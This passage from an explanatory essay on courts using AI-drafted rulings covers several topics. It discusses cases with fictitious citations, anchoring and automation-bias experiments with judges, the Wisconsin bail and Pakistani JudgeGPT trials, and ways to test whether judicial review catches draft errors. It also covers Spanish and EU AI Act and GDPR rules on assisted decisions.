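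Eight days later, the judges added a note about California's standard for AI in judging, which took effect in September 2025. The standard tells judges who use generative AI in deciding cases to take reasonable steps to verify the material, including anything others prepare for them. The judges thought that, on its face, the standard applies only when judges or their own staff use AI, but they considered it just as important for a court to check the citations in orders that lawyers draft.

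In its opinion, the court criticised the commissioner's order but did not discipline her or suggest that she or her staff used AI. Some accounts of the decision go further. At the Stanford conference, a San Diego judge described it as a reprimand of the trial judge and said it put judges on notice that signing AI-generated work unchecked is grounds for discipline. Barmann (2026), a supervising judge, stays closer to the text in *Don't sign blind*, writing that judges now share the responsibility for making sure that the law they rely on is real.

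In May, a different panel reversed a ruling with a very similar flaw. In the California Court of Appeal case *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had sought a protective order for her son against his father. After a four-day trial, the father's lawyer filed a brief that cited a fictitious case and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge about both. The judge still copied the passage into her ruling, including a missing space after a section symbol, and changed little besides the mother's name. She denied the protective order. The appeal judges ordered a new judge to take over the case.

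Their opinion never mentions AI, and the trial judge made the much older mistake of pasting in a party's brief. Together, the two decisions show how much can depend on a timely objection. The mother objected and got another chance. Torres did not, so the order stood even though the appeal court agreed it was defective.

| Process | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
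|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand draft in Los Angeles | Once the judge makes it final | Yes | The motion waits | The court requires review and editing, which can start from the draft |
| Research memo in Riverside | Not by itself | Yes | The motion waits | Possibly not, since the judge may start from the memo |
| Clerk's draft in Mississippi | Yes, it paused a state law | Yes | A draft should wait, but this one went onto the docket | No, it skipped the usual review |
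| Lawyer's proposed order in the dog case | Once the commissioner signed it | Yes, it gave legal reasons for her ruling | The order waits for a signature | Yes, she had heard both parties |

The case in the last row is a warning about the fourth question. The commissioner heard the witnesses and reached her own conclusion before seeing any draft, as a judge does in Shenzhen, but she still signed an order that relied on law nobody had checked.

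### Suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips, a party to a family case in Nevada, tried to hold a judge personally responsible for a ruling he believed AI had made. Judge Mari Parlade had rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked the required heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said the motions did contain those words, though not all in capitals. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips took this as proof that the judge had left the documents entirely to AI and never looked at the result.

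The mistake proves very little, because a clerk with a checklist or a judge who read the rule too strictly could also have made it. An ordinary text search is more likely to mishandle capital letters than a current language model is. Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, had been involved in at least nine earlier federal cases over state court matters and had succeeded in none of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

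American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The exceptions are acts that are not judicial and cases where the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" cannot be a judicial act and a judge has no power to delegate all of her decision-making.

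Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal function of a judge, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, and whether the dispute centres on a case before the judge and arose from dealing with the judge in an official role. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is plainly a normal function. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Navarro did not need to settle that question, since absolute judicial immunity would have protected Parlade even if the allegation were true. She also did not rule on whether a judge may leave a decision to AI.

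This approach is close to Justice Kerr's dissent in *Pintarich*, whereas Phillips needed something like the majority's view that a decision requires a mental process.

The result is defensible because an allegation that a judge relied on AI is easy to make and very hard to disprove. Without immunity, a misplaced capital letter could be enough for a litigant to sue a judge. But immunity also applies in full when the allegation is correct, which leaves the losing party with only the remedies inside the court system.

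### What a losing party can still do

The quickest remedy is to ask the judge to withdraw the ruling. This worked in New Jersey and Mississippi because the errors were visible in the rulings themselves. A party can object to a fake case like *Twigg* without knowing whether it came from a chatbot or a blogger. The bakery has a harder task because a ruling that overlooks its email looks like any other ruling it disagrees with.

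It can also appeal. American appeal courts generally review summary judgments afresh, so they could find the email on page 212 and order a trial even if they never learned how the draft was produced. But an appeal takes money and often months. It is harder still in Los Angeles, where a shortage of court reporters leaves many hearings without a transcript. Torres lost his remaining argument in the dog case partly because he had chosen to appeal without a record of the hearing.

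Appeal judges defer more to rulings that depend on a judge's discretion, such as the approval of a class action settlement, and presume that they are correct. The judges in the dog case added that they can accept that a trial court considered a factor even if it did not mention it. That presumption is sensible when a judge has read the file and writes only about what seemed important, but much less so when the judge has adopted a draft from software that missed an exhibit, because nobody may have considered the exhibit. The losing party could make that argument only if it knew about the draft.

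Disciplining judges depends on the same knowledge. A litigant can complain to the body that supervises judges' conduct, but a suspicion like Phillips's gives investigators little evidence. Even a successful complaint may not help the complainant's own case. Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeal court, told the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that courts sanction lawyers for their mistakes, but when judges make them, "it becomes the law". In Mississippi, Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over his law clerk's conduct.

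The mother in *H. C. v. Contreras* could prove that the judge had copied the father's brief because she had the brief and could compare it with the ruling. A party in Los Angeles has no draft to compare. The court could solve this by storing each Learned Hand draft with the case file and releasing it to an appeal court on request. Judges might resist, since their clerks' drafts normally stay private. But a clerk's draft is one lawyer's work for one judge, and the case for secrecy is weaker for drafts from a commercial product that a public court is paying to test.

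## What experiments show about judges who see a recommendation first

The Los Angeles judge who warned that even a rejected draft becomes a reference point was describing anchoring. This effect can occur even when the first figure is plainly irrelevant. Automation bias, by contrast, depends on trust in the software. A judge who has found the software right a hundred times has good reason to expect it to be right again, so she checks the next draft less carefully.

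A court's software could produce both effects. If it proposes £1,350 in the café dispute, anchoring may keep the judge's award close to that figure even after she has studied the photographs herself. If its draft in the bakery's case omits the email on page 212, automation bias makes her less likely to open the exhibits at all.

### Figures that judges were supposed to ignore

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for anchoring and four other mental shortcuts. For the anchoring test, the judges read about an invented lawsuit in which a company's delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff. The company admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it.

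Nearly every judge refused the request, which was frivolous given the injuries. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports that the judges who had ruled on it then awarded an average of $882,000, while those who never saw it awarded $1,249,000. The groups were fairly small, with 50 and 66 judges respectively, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The $367,000 gap came from a figure the judges had just rejected, which fits the Los Angeles judge's description well.

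The three researchers later found that figures judges were legally required to disregard had the same effect. In one experiment, judges who learned from settlement talks that the plaintiff would have accepted $175,000 awarded less than judges who had heard no figure, while those who learned of a $10 million demand awarded more. In an invented discrimination case, the plaintiff mentioned someone with a similar claim on a television court show. When the judges also heard that this person had won $415,300, their median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. Researchers in Germany had judges roll two dice before sentencing an imaginary robber, and the total influenced the sentence.

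Rachlinski and colleagues admit that most of these figures could have carried some information. For example, a defendant who values a case at under $75,000 might know something about it. Only the dice were plainly meaningless, and the judges may not have taken that exercise seriously because rolling dice is so strange.

A draft ruling is meant to give the judge useful information, so she may well improve her award by moving it towards the draft's figure. The experiments make it likely that she would also move towards a bad figure, but none of them used a draft ruling, so they do not show how far she would move.

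One explanation of anchoring suggests why she would find this hard to notice. In an experiment on ordinary people, those who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight, but their estimates of its height and of how many grand pianos would balance it did not change. On this explanation, they imagined the same giraffe but converted its weight into pounds differently. If judges convert harm into money in a similar way, a judge could understand exactly why the shelves fell and still settle on a figure too close to £1,350.

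Having to give reasons may not protect a judge from anchoring. In an earlier experiment by Rachlinski and his co-authors, asking judges to explain their awards did not reduce the influence of an irrelevant figure. Other studies have found that experience reduces anchoring without removing it.

### Bail advice in Wisconsin

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a field trial with real criminal bail cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total. Because the trial concerned criminal bail, its results apply to civil claims only with caution.

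Soon after an arrest, a judge in Dane County decides whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers showed the judge this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

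Judges made the same choice as the tool in 69.9% of cases when they could not see its recommendation and in 75.5% when they could. In the published counts, when the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the advice and 52% when they saw it. But the share of all arrested people who got cash bail stayed at about a quarter, because judges also followed more of the recommendations for release. The advice had more effect on who got cash bail than on how many people did, which may be why *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, reported little overall effect on judges' decisions.

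Researchers cannot easily measure whether the advice made decisions more accurate, because once a judge has imposed cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, say 750, would commit no crime if released without bail. Judges without the advice release 600 of those people and judges with it release 620, so they impose unnecessary bail on 150 and 130 people respectively. The researchers can observe the 600 and the 620 but not the 750, and the difference in unnecessary bail is 20 whatever the unknown number is.

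Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy when judges saw the tool's advice. Following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed. The same was true of Llama 3, an openly available language model, when the researchers gave it the tool's information about each person and asked it to decide. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had only a short list of facts, while the judges had a hearing.

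Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on bail and sentencing and concluded that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on judges. A newer randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, also concerns bail. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to look for better ways of advising judges.

These results are mildly reassuring about automation bias, since the Wisconsin judges rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. But a bail recommendation is easier to reject than a draft ruling, because the judge only has to make the other choice. The researchers could also check bail decisions against what released defendants later did, whereas no later event will show whether the carpenter in the café case deserved £1,350.

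### An AI assistant for judges in Pakistan

Pakistan's trial courts have tested a language model on a much larger scale. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe the assistant, JudgeGPT, in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built it with the country's judiciary using OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. When a judge types a question, the system finds the ten best-matching passages in this collection and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to those passages.

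The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. They gave 1,197 judges JudgeGPT and a course on using it, 180 judges JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 judges only the general course. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent the tool about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 from judges who had the tool but only the general course.

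Districts where more judges had received the tool and the course in the first round closed more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of judges had, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals within the trial courts did not rise. It is too early to know whether higher courts will reverse more of the rulings, because those appeals can take years.

The estimated gain looks too large for the tool alone. If a fifth of a district's judges raised its total by 6.3%, each must have closed nearly a third more cases. The judges in the study decided 115 cases a month on average, so each would have closed over 400 extra cases a year, which is more than the number of prompts. The course may have helped in other ways, but chance or differences between districts could also have inflated the estimate. Although the researchers assigned judges at random, a district's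 share of trained judges also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered.

Judges in this trial chose when to consult the software, so they did not routinely start from a draft. Nearly 60% of their prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently decided the outcome and wanted help writing the ruling, much as judges do in Shenzhen. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write a ruling with little guidance. These prompts came closest to AI-drafted rulings, but Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether the judges caught the model's mistakes.

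A GPT model assessed the quality of the writing by comparing opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and the specific course, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. This is decent evidence that the legal writing didn't get worse, but a clear and well-argued ruling can still overlook an exhibit.

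### Models that decide the case themselves

In the Wisconsin and Pakistan trials, a human judge made every decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had a model decide instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was portrayed sympathetically. The Washington Post noted that legally irrelevant details swayed the human judges more easily, which it thought could show either their fallibility or their wisdom (reproduced in University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

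*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a claim by a passenger hurt in a friend's car. The researchers varied where the accident happened (which affects whose law applies), how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a firm rule or a flexible standard. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 always gave the legally correct answer, while the judges did not always do so. GPT-5 therefore applied the law strictly, as GPT-4o had. Companies have since released stronger models, and these two experiments do not show how those would behave.

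Posner nevertheless thinks models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture he gave in April 2026. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post, concludes that AI should support human judges instead of replacing them. Posner and Saran say that the AI model Claude wrote the post and that they edited it lightly, so it is weak evidence of what they think.

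*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This consistency is an advantage if the typical sentence is about right, but a model that is consistently too harsh would over-punish every defendant.

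These experiments define a good decision in different ways. Posner and Saran compared answers with the law as written, while the sentencing study used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. The Wisconsin researchers looked at what people did after release. A model could do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

None of the experiments measures how often judges notice that a draft ruling is wrong. The Wisconsin trial comes closest. Its researchers checked whether judges overrode the tool in the right cases, and found no clear sign that seeing its advice made them better at doing so. But the tool predicted a person's behaviour, and a court that wants to use AI drafts needs evidence about legal rulings.

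### Why the override rate is not enough

Courts usually know how many drafts their judges changed, and a low override rate is an easy figure to publish. To see how little it can reveal, suppose that software produces N drafts and that a share e of them is wrong. The judges who review them catch a share d of the wrong ones and never change a correct draft. The number of errors that remain is then:

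N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose a hypothetical court has 1,000 drafts, of which 6% are wrong. Its judges are in a hurry and catch 40% of the errors, so they change 24 drafts and leave 36 errors. A second court has better software, so only 2.8% of its 1,000 drafts are wrong, and its more careful judges catch 85% of those. They also change about 24 drafts, but only about four errors remain.

Real judges sometimes change a correct draft. Suppose a third court has the same 60 wrong drafts as the first, and its judges change 24 correct drafts and make each one wrong. The court ends up with 84 errors, compared with 60 if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

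| | Hurried review | Careful review | Harmful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 24 | about 24 | 0 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Override rate | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Errors remaining | 36 | about 4 | 84 |

An override rate alone cannot show whether review works, because all three courts could truthfully report that judges had reviewed every draft and changed 2.4% of them.

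### Checks that could show whether review works

A court can measure what share of wrong drafts its judges correct by giving them some drafts that it knows are wrong. Suppose it mixes 50 of these into their work over several months and the judges correct 20, or 40%. If they also correct 24 wrong drafts among 1,000 ordinary ones, the court can estimate that about 60 of the 1,000 were wrong (24 divided by 0.4) and that the judges missed about 36.

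This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 planted drafts. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which would leave between about 21 and 63 errors. That is still precise enough to distinguish the hurried court from the careful one.

The planted mistakes also have to resemble the software's real ones. If the court plants only invented citations, which a judge can catch by looking them up, it will overestimate how often she would notice a missing email. The court needs a reliable way to keep drafts with planted mistakes from becoming orders. Otherwise, it should use files from closed cases.

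In Maryland, mistakes on sentencing forms produced wrong recommendations, and a study cited by Rachlinski and colleagues found that these influenced the sentences judges imposed. This is evidence from real courts that judges do not catch every wrong recommendation, though it again comes from criminal cases.

A court can also ask the judge to record her own view before she sees the draft. In the café case, she might read the file and write "£1,100, two shelves badly fixed". She then sees the software's figure of £1,350 and gives her final answer. If she changes to £1,350, she should be able to point to something in the draft that she had missed. Over many cases, the court would learn how often judges move towards the draft and whether they have a good reason. She has to do most of the work before the software can help, however, so a busy court might do this for one case in twenty.

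The Wisconsin trial supports the logic of this check, although it did not record any judge's first view. The researchers withheld the recommendation in half the cases and so learned what judges would have decided without it. A court could do the same with draft rulings without giving judges extra paperwork. It would learn how much the drafts change decisions across the judges as a group, but not which judges they influence.

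Neither method shows which decision was right. To find out, the court could pick finished cases at random and have a second judge decide them from the beginning, without seeing the draft or the first ruling. If that judge reheard 100 cases and recognised every error, the chance of finding no errors would be about 3% for the hurried court and about two in three for the careful one. A hundred rehearings would therefore help distinguish the two courts, but they would take time from the judges the software is meant to relieve.

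The second judge will sometimes disagree with a ruling that was defensible. The two lawyers in the Pakistani study, for example, disagreed on about a quarter of the opinions they compared. The court would therefore also need to rehear some cases that judges decided without software, to learn how often two judges differ anyway. Rehearings are still better evidence than appeals, which the Pakistani study used, because appeal figures leave out parties who don't notice an error or can't afford to appeal.

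The simplest check is a minimum review time. A court could stop a judge from signing a draft until its file has been open for, say, ten minutes. This would prevent anyone from approving forty drafts in an hour, but a judge could leave the file open without reading it. Ten minutes is also plenty for an unpaid invoice but far too little for 300 pages of exhibits. The Wisconsin and Pakistan trials provide no evidence on whether a minimum time improves decisions. Pakistani judges with the tool reported spending about as many hours on legal research as those without it, but that does not show how long they spent checking any particular answer.

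### Japan's test on concluded cases

Japan's Supreme Court plans to test generative AI on the records of finished civil cases. It has requested about 60 million yen for AI-related work in the 2027 fiscal year, its first such request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Top Court to Test AI Use in Civil Trials* (2026). Judges and other officials will use an AI system to produce rough summaries of the records and lists of the points in dispute. The court also plans a system to keep personal information and trade secrets from leaking. In January and February 2026, six mid-career judges from the district courts in Tokyo and Osaka ran a smaller test with mock trial records.

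The four questions apply to the tools in these trials as follows.

| Tool | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail recommendation in Wisconsin | Not by itself | No, it applies a formula | The decision waits for the judge | The trial did not require it |
| JudgeGPT in Pakistan | Not by itself | Sometimes, depending on the prompt | The case waits for the judge | The judge chooses when to ask |
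| Summaries and issue lists in Japan's test | No, the cases are over | To some extent, in choosing what is in dispute | Nothing changes for the parties | Depends on how the court runs the test |

Using concluded cases protects the parties, as it does when the Los Angeles court tests its software on motions that judges have already decided. It also lets a court plant errors without harming anyone. The Japanese court could take a case that depended on whether the defendant received a notice, remove that issue from the AI's list, and give the list and the file to a judge who has never seen the case. Doing this with 50 cases would show how often judges find an issue missing from the list.

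## Spanish and European Union law on assisted and automated decisions

European lawmakers have already written rules for machine-drafted court documents, although nobody has yet measured how often judges notice what such drafts leave out. Spain classifies court acts by how much of the work a computer does. Two European Union (EU) laws also apply to Spanish courts. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate toys and machinery, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions computers can make about people without human involvement. A court's tool can comply with one of these laws and still breach another.

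### Automated, proactive and assisted acts

Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 covers the use of digital technology in Spain's courts, including electronic case files and video hearings. It defines an automated act as a procedural act that a suitably programmed system produces with no human involved in the individual case (BOE, 2023). Courts may automate routine steps and simple rulings that require no legal interpretation. The decree's examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies and certificates, and archiving a case that has met the conditions for closure.

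One item on the list, declaring a judgment final, has larger consequences, because it normally means that the time for an appeal has run out. Suppose the dispute over the café shelves took place in Seville and the owner lost. A program can easily compare the two dates, but it also has to check whether she has appealed. If her appeal has arrived but nobody has recorded it, the program will make the same mistake as an English court officer who enters a default judgment while the defence is still in the post room.

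A proactive act is an automated act that the system starts by itself, using information from one file for a different purpose. It can produce a warning or a direct effect in the same case, in another case, or in the files of another public body. The decree gives no example, but insolvency would be a natural one. When a court declares the café owner insolvent, the system could post a warning in the carpenter's case before he spends money on enforcement. It could also suspend the enforcement directly, if the law provides for that.

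The courts' systems must allow each automated or proactive act to be identified as automated, traced and justified. Staff must be able to perform the same acts without automation and to reverse those the system has already carried out. A wrong declaration of finality can therefore be reversed if someone notices it.

In an assisted act, the system generates all or part of a draft of a complex document, which can support a ruling. A typical example would be an order, with reasons, for the café owner to pay €1,350. The draft is not a ruling until the competent person validates it. The system may generate a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change every word. A Spanish court therefore could not have its software attach a draft to every motion before anyone asked. But the decree does not require the user to read the file first or to be the judge.

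| Class of act | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Sometimes, as when it declares a judgment final | No, the decree rules out legal interpretation | The act takes effect | Nobody reviews it unless someone objects |
| Proactive | A warning does not, but a direct effect can | No, for the same reason | The warning or effect follows | Nobody reviews it unless someone objects |
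| Assisted | Once the competent person validates the draft | Yes, it can | The draft has no effect | The decree does not require it |

Spanish lawyers have had to work out whether "automated" includes AI. Julià Pijoan, in *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas* (2026), argues that the term excludes AI and covers only deterministic software, which applies fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. That reading fits the ban on legal interpretation. It also fits the decree's requirement that decision criteria be public and objective, because a court can publish a rule about deadlines in one line.

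But the same requirement applies to assisted acts, where it is harder to meet. A court that drafts with a language model could publish its instructions to the model and its test results, but it could not list the criteria by which the model produced a figure of €1,350 instead of €1,200. The decree does not address whether the instructions and test results would be enough.

### Whether a click counts as validation

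A draft may be validated by a judge, a prosecutor or a *letrado*, the legally trained official who runs the procedural side of a Spanish court, each acting within their own powers and on their own responsibility. They must validate the final text, sign or authenticate it electronically, and meet any other requirements of procedural law. The decree does not define validation, set a minimum time for it, or require a record of which documents the judge opened.

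One can reasonably argue that a single click is enough to make an order the judge's own decision. The judge has the authority to issue the order, the system identifies her as the person who clicked, and she has accepted responsibility for the result. Courts generally treat a signed order as the judge's own without asking how closely she read it. The rule would also be easy to apply, since nobody would have to investigate what she was thinking, as the Australian court did in *Pintarich* over a letter the tax office had sent without reading it.

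The decree's wording, however, suggests that validation means more than signing, because it lists the electronic signature as an additional requirement. The judge's freedom to rewrite the whole draft would also mean little if she had no duty to consider whether it needed rewriting. Spain's constitution requires judgments to give reasons, which suggests that someone with the power to judge must have adopted those reasons.

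This second reading is better but hard to enforce. An order that a judge studied for an hour looks the same in the file as one she approved in ten seconds. The duty to make an act identifiable and traceable is in the article on automated and proactive acts, not the one on drafts. The decree does require a record of decisions for assisted acts too, but it does not specify whether that record must include the draft the judge started from. The café owner's best ground for an appeal would be a visible flaw in the order, such as its failure to mention her photographs.

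Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the file, the time, the competence and the power to reach a different result. The decree guarantees the judge's power to change the draft and leaves her competence to the ordinary rules on who may decide what. She can easily access the file when it is electronic. The software was meant to address heavy caseloads, but the time she has for review still depends on how many cases the court assigns her.

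### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but requires, among other things, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8 covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers their use by anyone who does this work on a court's behalf, such as a court-appointed expert.

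The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the two kinds of help in that entry as alternatives, so a tool that only interprets the law is covered even if it never applies it to the case. The Commission released this draft for comment in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* points out that the guidelines will still guide enforcement.

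Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, excludes from the high-risk class software used for purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include removing names from judgments and communication between staff. The recital also says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create obligations, so this sentence does not by itself require a human to make the final decision.

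Other software falls within point 8 but can be exempt under Article 6(3). The two most relevant exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates, and preparatory tasks, which take place before the assessment and must have very little influence on it. The Act also exempts tools that improve work a person has already finished, and tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, for example by predicting a debtor's reliability from her personal data. The company or court that provides the system makes the first assessment of whether it qualifies.

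According to the European Commission, a provider cannot make a high-risk system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. Software that writes the reasoning of a judgment is therefore high-risk even if a judge signs the judgment. In Brazil, by contrast, a judge's supervision can make such drafting low-risk.

### A scheduler, a summariser, a triage tool and a draft-order tool

A scheduling tool is the easiest to classify. If it assigns cases according to judges' specialisms, workloads and holidays, it does administrative work and isn't high-risk. That could change if it also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction, or whether one judge or a panel should hear the case.

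Whether a summariser is high-risk depends on what it summarises. Writing short descriptions of published judgments for a case-law database is a narrow procedural task. Software that identifies and summarises the relevant legal issues in a case is likely to be high-risk, as would probably be software that lists disputed points, as in Japan's test. But under the guidelines, a tool that reconstructs a chronology from the evidence falls outside point 8 altogether, because it organises material without evaluating it.

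This last distinction is too simple, because choosing which events to include in a chronology is a kind of evaluation. A chronology that omitted the building manager's email in the bakery's case would mislead the judge as badly as a summary that omitted it.

A triage tool can be high-risk or exempt, depending on what it does. If it reads a claim and labels it a contract case or an inheritance case, it falls within point 8 but qualifies for an exemption. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether the court should admit the claim, even if staff review the recommendation, unless the check is purely technical. Labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" is also more than a narrow procedural task. Software that put the café owner's one-line defence in a group with no real defence would therefore be high-risk. The guidelines are right to treat such a sorting decision as a judgment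 on the merits.

A tool that drafts orders is high-risk, and no exemption applies. The guidelines expressly include software that drafts decisions in small claims, and even software that generates payment orders for undisputed debts. The Commission's reason is that the output is so close to the final decision.

Courts cannot avoid these results by buying a system's parts separately. One example in the guidelines is a system for repetitive cases that groups claims with similar facts, searches earlier decisions, and suggests text for the judgment. Grouping alone would qualify for an exemption, but the combined system is high-risk because the three functions together can influence the outcome of each case. MIDAS, the software in Ceará, only groups rulings that judges have already made, so a European version would probably count as clerical.

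The timing of a tool's use can also change its classification. Suppose the judge drafts her own ruling in the bakery's case, then runs software that compares it with the file and lists factual questions she has not addressed, perhaps pointing to the building manager's email. The guidelines exempt this use as an improvement to finished human work, as long as the software does not suggest what the answer should be. If the software supplied the same questions before she had formed a view, it could be high-risk. This distinction sensibly encourages judges to use the tool after drafting, which leaves them to form their own view and is also a good way to catch omissions.

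A general chatbot is harder to classify because the Act classifies systems by the purpose their provider intended, and the provider may never have offered the chatbot to courts. If a court adopts it for drafting judgments, the Act can shift the provider's duties to the court. This would do little about an intern who uses a chatbot without telling anyone, as happened in New Jersey. Point 8 also does not cover tools that lawyers use for their own clients, even though a judge may copy a lawyer's text into her ruling.

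### What Article 14 requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

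These duties address automation bias more seriously than Spain's decree does, but they mostly concern what the tool allows and who is in charge of it. The Act does not require a judge to open the exhibits before reading the draft. A court could buy well-designed software, train its judges well, and then give each of them forty drafts an hour to review. It would be difficult to call that effective oversight, but the Act sets no limit on the number of drafts per hour.

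The Act requires an organisation to inform people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, a protection that litigants in Los Angeles lack. The café owner should therefore learn that a draft-order tool helped with her case, though not necessarily what the draft contained.

None of this applies to court systems yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this date covers the administration of justice and is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

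Some tools will have longer to comply, because a system already in service before the starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model, so a second court that installs the same product in 2028 might also benefit. For public authorities the exemption is temporary, since the original Act gave their older systems until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, courts and suppliers could disagree about whether replacing the language model inside a drafting tool significantly changes its design. It should normally count as a significant change, since a new model can make different mistakes.

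### When a recommendation is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to pay €1,350 clearly has a legal effect. A court might think Article 22 does not apply if a judge signs the order, because the decision is then not "solely" automated.

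The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that assumption much less safe in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

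The CJEU held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (as quoted by Michalsons, a South African law firm). Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, observes that this conclusion rested on the referring German court's factual finding that a bank would refuse the loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low.

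The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have to ask the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain them. Firms could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody has complained.

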